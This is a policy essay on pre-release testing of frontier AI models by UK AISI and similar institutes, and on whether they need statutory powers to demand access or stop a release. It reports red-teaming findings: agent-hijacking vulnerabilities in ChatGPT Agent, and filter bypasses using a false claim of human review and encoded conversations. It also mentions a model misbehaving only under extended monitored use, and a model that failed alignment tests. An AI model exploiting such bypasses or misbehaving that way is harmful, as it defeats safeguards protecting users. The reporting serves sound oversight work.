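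Some dangers may appear only during extended use. The think tank Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before its staff used it more widely. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while the company was monitoring that use. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to test in a short period.

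But later testing cannot replace testing before release. Ordinary customers get a model with safeguards on and usage limits, so an institute would still need special access to measure its full abilities. Ticong (2026) observes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI lost the chance for its findings to lead to changes before launch. If a model can help someone make a weapon, discovering this a month after release may be too late.

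## Can institutes change anything if they cannot demand access or stop a release?

Even an institute with a good test and enough time to run it has to rely on the company to act on the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), a blog post from the week before the Seoul AI summit, argues that testing is meaningful only if the law lets a regulator refuse approval before a product goes on sale.

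The post's model is drug approval. A drug company has to meet a regulator's standards for quality, safety and efficacy, and supply the evidence, including clinical trial results. Companies help shape the standards, for example by working out with the regulator what a trial should measure, but the regulator makes the final decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute likens voluntary AI testing to a system in which drug companies set all the standards and nobody can reject a drug.

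It therefore wanted Parliament to give UK AISI and sector regulators new powers to compel companies to provide models, training data and documentation, possibly as a condition of operating in a market of nearly 70 million people. They would also be able to block a dangerous release or take an unsafe product off the market. According to the post, established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, so the industry might have to pay fees or levies.

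According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a new, dedicated regulator in a July 2026 report. The regulator could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene over harms. The institute credits UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but finds it disconnected from regulatory action. Setting conditions would be milder than a veto. The regulator could, for example, allow a launch once the company had repaired a particular filter.

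### How far the drug comparison holds

The comparison with drug regulation is right about the burden of proof. A drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it works and is acceptably safe. Without such a regulator, testers have to find a problem with an AI model before the launch date the company has chosen, and the launch goes ahead if they run out of time.

It is less clear what an approval would certify. Regulators know roughly how people will use a drug, but the Ada Lovelace Institute itself argues that tests of a model reveal very little about the safety of the products built on it. If so, a regulator that licensed models based on those tests would often not understand what it was licensing. The post proposes that sector regulators test products in context. That would suit a medical chatbot, but it would miss criminals who use a model to hack hospitals, because they would not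 submit a product for approval.

Testers can also establish a danger much more easily than they can rule one out, so a decision to stop a release because they found a specific danger would have stronger evidence behind it than a licence issued because they found none. Drug regulation depends on licences issued when no such danger is found, but it backs them with large trials that have no equivalent yet in AI testing.

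A national ban also does not stop a model being used abroad. Refusing a drug in Britain protects British patients, but a model on sale only in America could still help someone attack a British bank. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (oliritchie), a Substack post in favour of a regulator, considers a version of this objection, that a virus made with an American model would not stop at the border because Britain had banned the model. The post accepts the point for the gravest international risks but not for others. Britain can, for example, keep out a model that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, whatever the US decides.

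### Two interruptions in access

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused access, contrary to what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park.

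To outsiders, a slow negotiation over terms can look like a refusal. Either way, access improved without a new law. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. According to Westminster Brief, a minister later told Parliament that UK AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic over Mythos. That engagement could have been anything from a phone call to a full evaluation.

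The interruption in 2026 had a different cause. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies", and said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

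Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model within a month that Anthropic had not submitted, after Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This suggests that the government was involved in the earlier case as well, though Anthropic declined to comment.

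On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters carried the story but got no immediate response from the White House or either company, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days from Politico's report, or longer if it included Mythos 5.1. By December UK AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, a version ordinary customers cannot get.

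In 2024, a British law on access would have settled the matter with any company that wanted to sell in Britain. In September 2026, it would have given the companies a legal reason to turn down a White House request, but they would have had to weigh that against their relations with their own government. Those relations were already delicate. In June, the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed licences to offer its two leading models to foreigners, as the University of Surrey recounts. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July. If Washington refused a licence to share a model with UK AISI, Britain could punish the company under its own law for withholding the model, but sharing it would still be illegal in America.

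### What companies have fixed

Companies have repaired several flaws that institutes reported to them, so testing without legal powers is not as useless as *Safety first?* suggests.

The clearest case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in the agent. An attacker could have combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

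UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says these led to engineering fixes, changes in how it enforces its policies and further training of its filters.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had got past an early version of its filters by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. They had also found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the filters did not recognise them. Anthropic says it patched the first weakness and restructured its safeguards to deal with attacks of the second kind.

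The institutes give the same account but rely on the companies for the details. NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements," and both NIST and the AI Security Institute refer readers to the two companies' posts. The companies and the institutes all benefit from reporting success, and nobody independent has published a check of the repairs. Still, the companies' accounts are specific, and a company has little reason to invent embarrassing security flaws in its own product.

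There may be many more cases. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the British science department's 2025 to 2026 annual report as evidence that UK AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before deployment. The count does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed.

### Repairing a safeguard and delaying a launch

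A company can often patch a filter in days and keep its launch date, and it wants to, since customers do not want strangers taking over their accounts. It loses far more by holding back a finished model, and none of these sources describes an institute's findings delaying or cancelling a release.

In the House of Lords, however, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, including some that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister replied that UK AISI had tested both before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. If the peer was right, Anthropic did what critics of voluntary testing predict. But testers routinely find some way round a model's safeguards, so the charge is serious only if these weaknesses were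 easy to exploit and Anthropic had not fixed them by launch. The peer did not establish either.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The case shows that a leading developer will give up a planned release over a safety result it trusts, but it is not evidence that an institute can stop a launch, because the tests were reportedly OpenAI's own. An institute might have most influence if companies built its tests into their own release rules, though they could drop those rules at any time.

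The British government had even less say over Mythos. Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous for general release and chose which businesses would get it early. UK AISI examined the model's capabilities but, as oliritchie complains, the government had no formal influence over the release plan, even if it disagreed.

### Does having no powers help?

Some people defend the lack of powers as an advantage. A company can show UK AISI a weakness, or a model that is misbehaving, without handing evidence to a body that might fine it or block a launch. The institute's staff also need the company's engineers to explain how its systems work, and a legal demand for access would not necessarily get them much of that help.

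This argument has some merit, since the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic depended on details of safeguards that neither company had to share. It can also be applied to hiring. UK AISI pays less than the private sector, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has brought top technical people into government. But they do not claim that the lack of powers attracted those people, who may want early access to the best models. Financial regulators, which have legal powers, also hire specialists.

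To address the worry about cooperation, Oliritchie proposes keeping UK AISI separate from the regulator, with strict limits on what they can tell each other. UK AISI already keeps companies' secrets from the British competition and communications regulators. An opinion piece at PoliticsHome instead proposes putting UK AISI on a statutory footing and giving it regulatory powers. That would be simpler and would let the people who find a danger act on it, but it would give companies a reason to tell the testers as little as possible.

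Separating the institute from the regulator creates a problem. Suppose UK AISI learns in confidence that a model can help make a pathogen. If it may not tell the regulator, the regulator's power to stop the release is useless, but if it has to, companies will treat the two bodies as one. The rules would need an exception to confidentiality for grave dangers, and companies would want to know in advance what counted as grave. A regulator could also order its own tests, though this would duplicate some work.

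Voluntary cooperation may also weaken as models become more dangerous. Companies currently get a useful free service from UK AISI, oliritchie observes, and its evaluation of Mythos drew attention to the model's abilities as much as to its risks. But once an institute has warned a company about a new danger, anyone the model later harms could use the warning in a negligence claim. A company that expected such a warning would then have a reason not to ask for the test.

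Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw another lesson from the September interruption. They accept that changing the position would take legislation, but they advise UK AISI to depend less on early access. It could, for instance, help British testing firms grow and do more research on how to verify AI systems and trace what AI agents do. This would keep the institute useful if companies stopped cooperating, but would do little to influence the release of the next model.

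### What the law could add

In November 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs backed new powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including no statutory powers for model access and no powers to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs call UK AISI's work invaluable and want to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it, but they find that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

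The power to stop a release matters most when an institute and a company disagree, because the company's judgement currently prevails. When they agree, the company will probably fix the problem anyway. The committee thinks that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. It also lists a lack of safety evidence before release as a gap, which is close to the drug regulator's approach of making the company prove its case. It recognises that any British law would be limited, because American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models.

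Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a general-purpose model itself, through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for refusing access or ignoring such a demand can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these enforcement powers. It does not make developers wait for approval before they launch, so the AI Office, like an institute, has to find a reason to intervene, but it can then order the developer to act.

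Britain began moving towards legislation on 12 October, when its AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Within days the government had tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical article for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for non-compliance. A developer could come within the bill indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or data centre used its model.

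As described, the clause deals more directly with access than with stopping a release. It might also not cover a model that no essential service has adopted yet, as is usual before launch. When the committee reported on 18 November, it still considered both powers missing.

Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. She also fears that companies will delay or withhold models from a country that regulates them. She cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the US, 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no law on frontier models, so such a law could not have caused its 7%. The four-point difference between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how many releases the EU's additional rules might delay or prevent, though other differences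 between the two markets could account for some of it.
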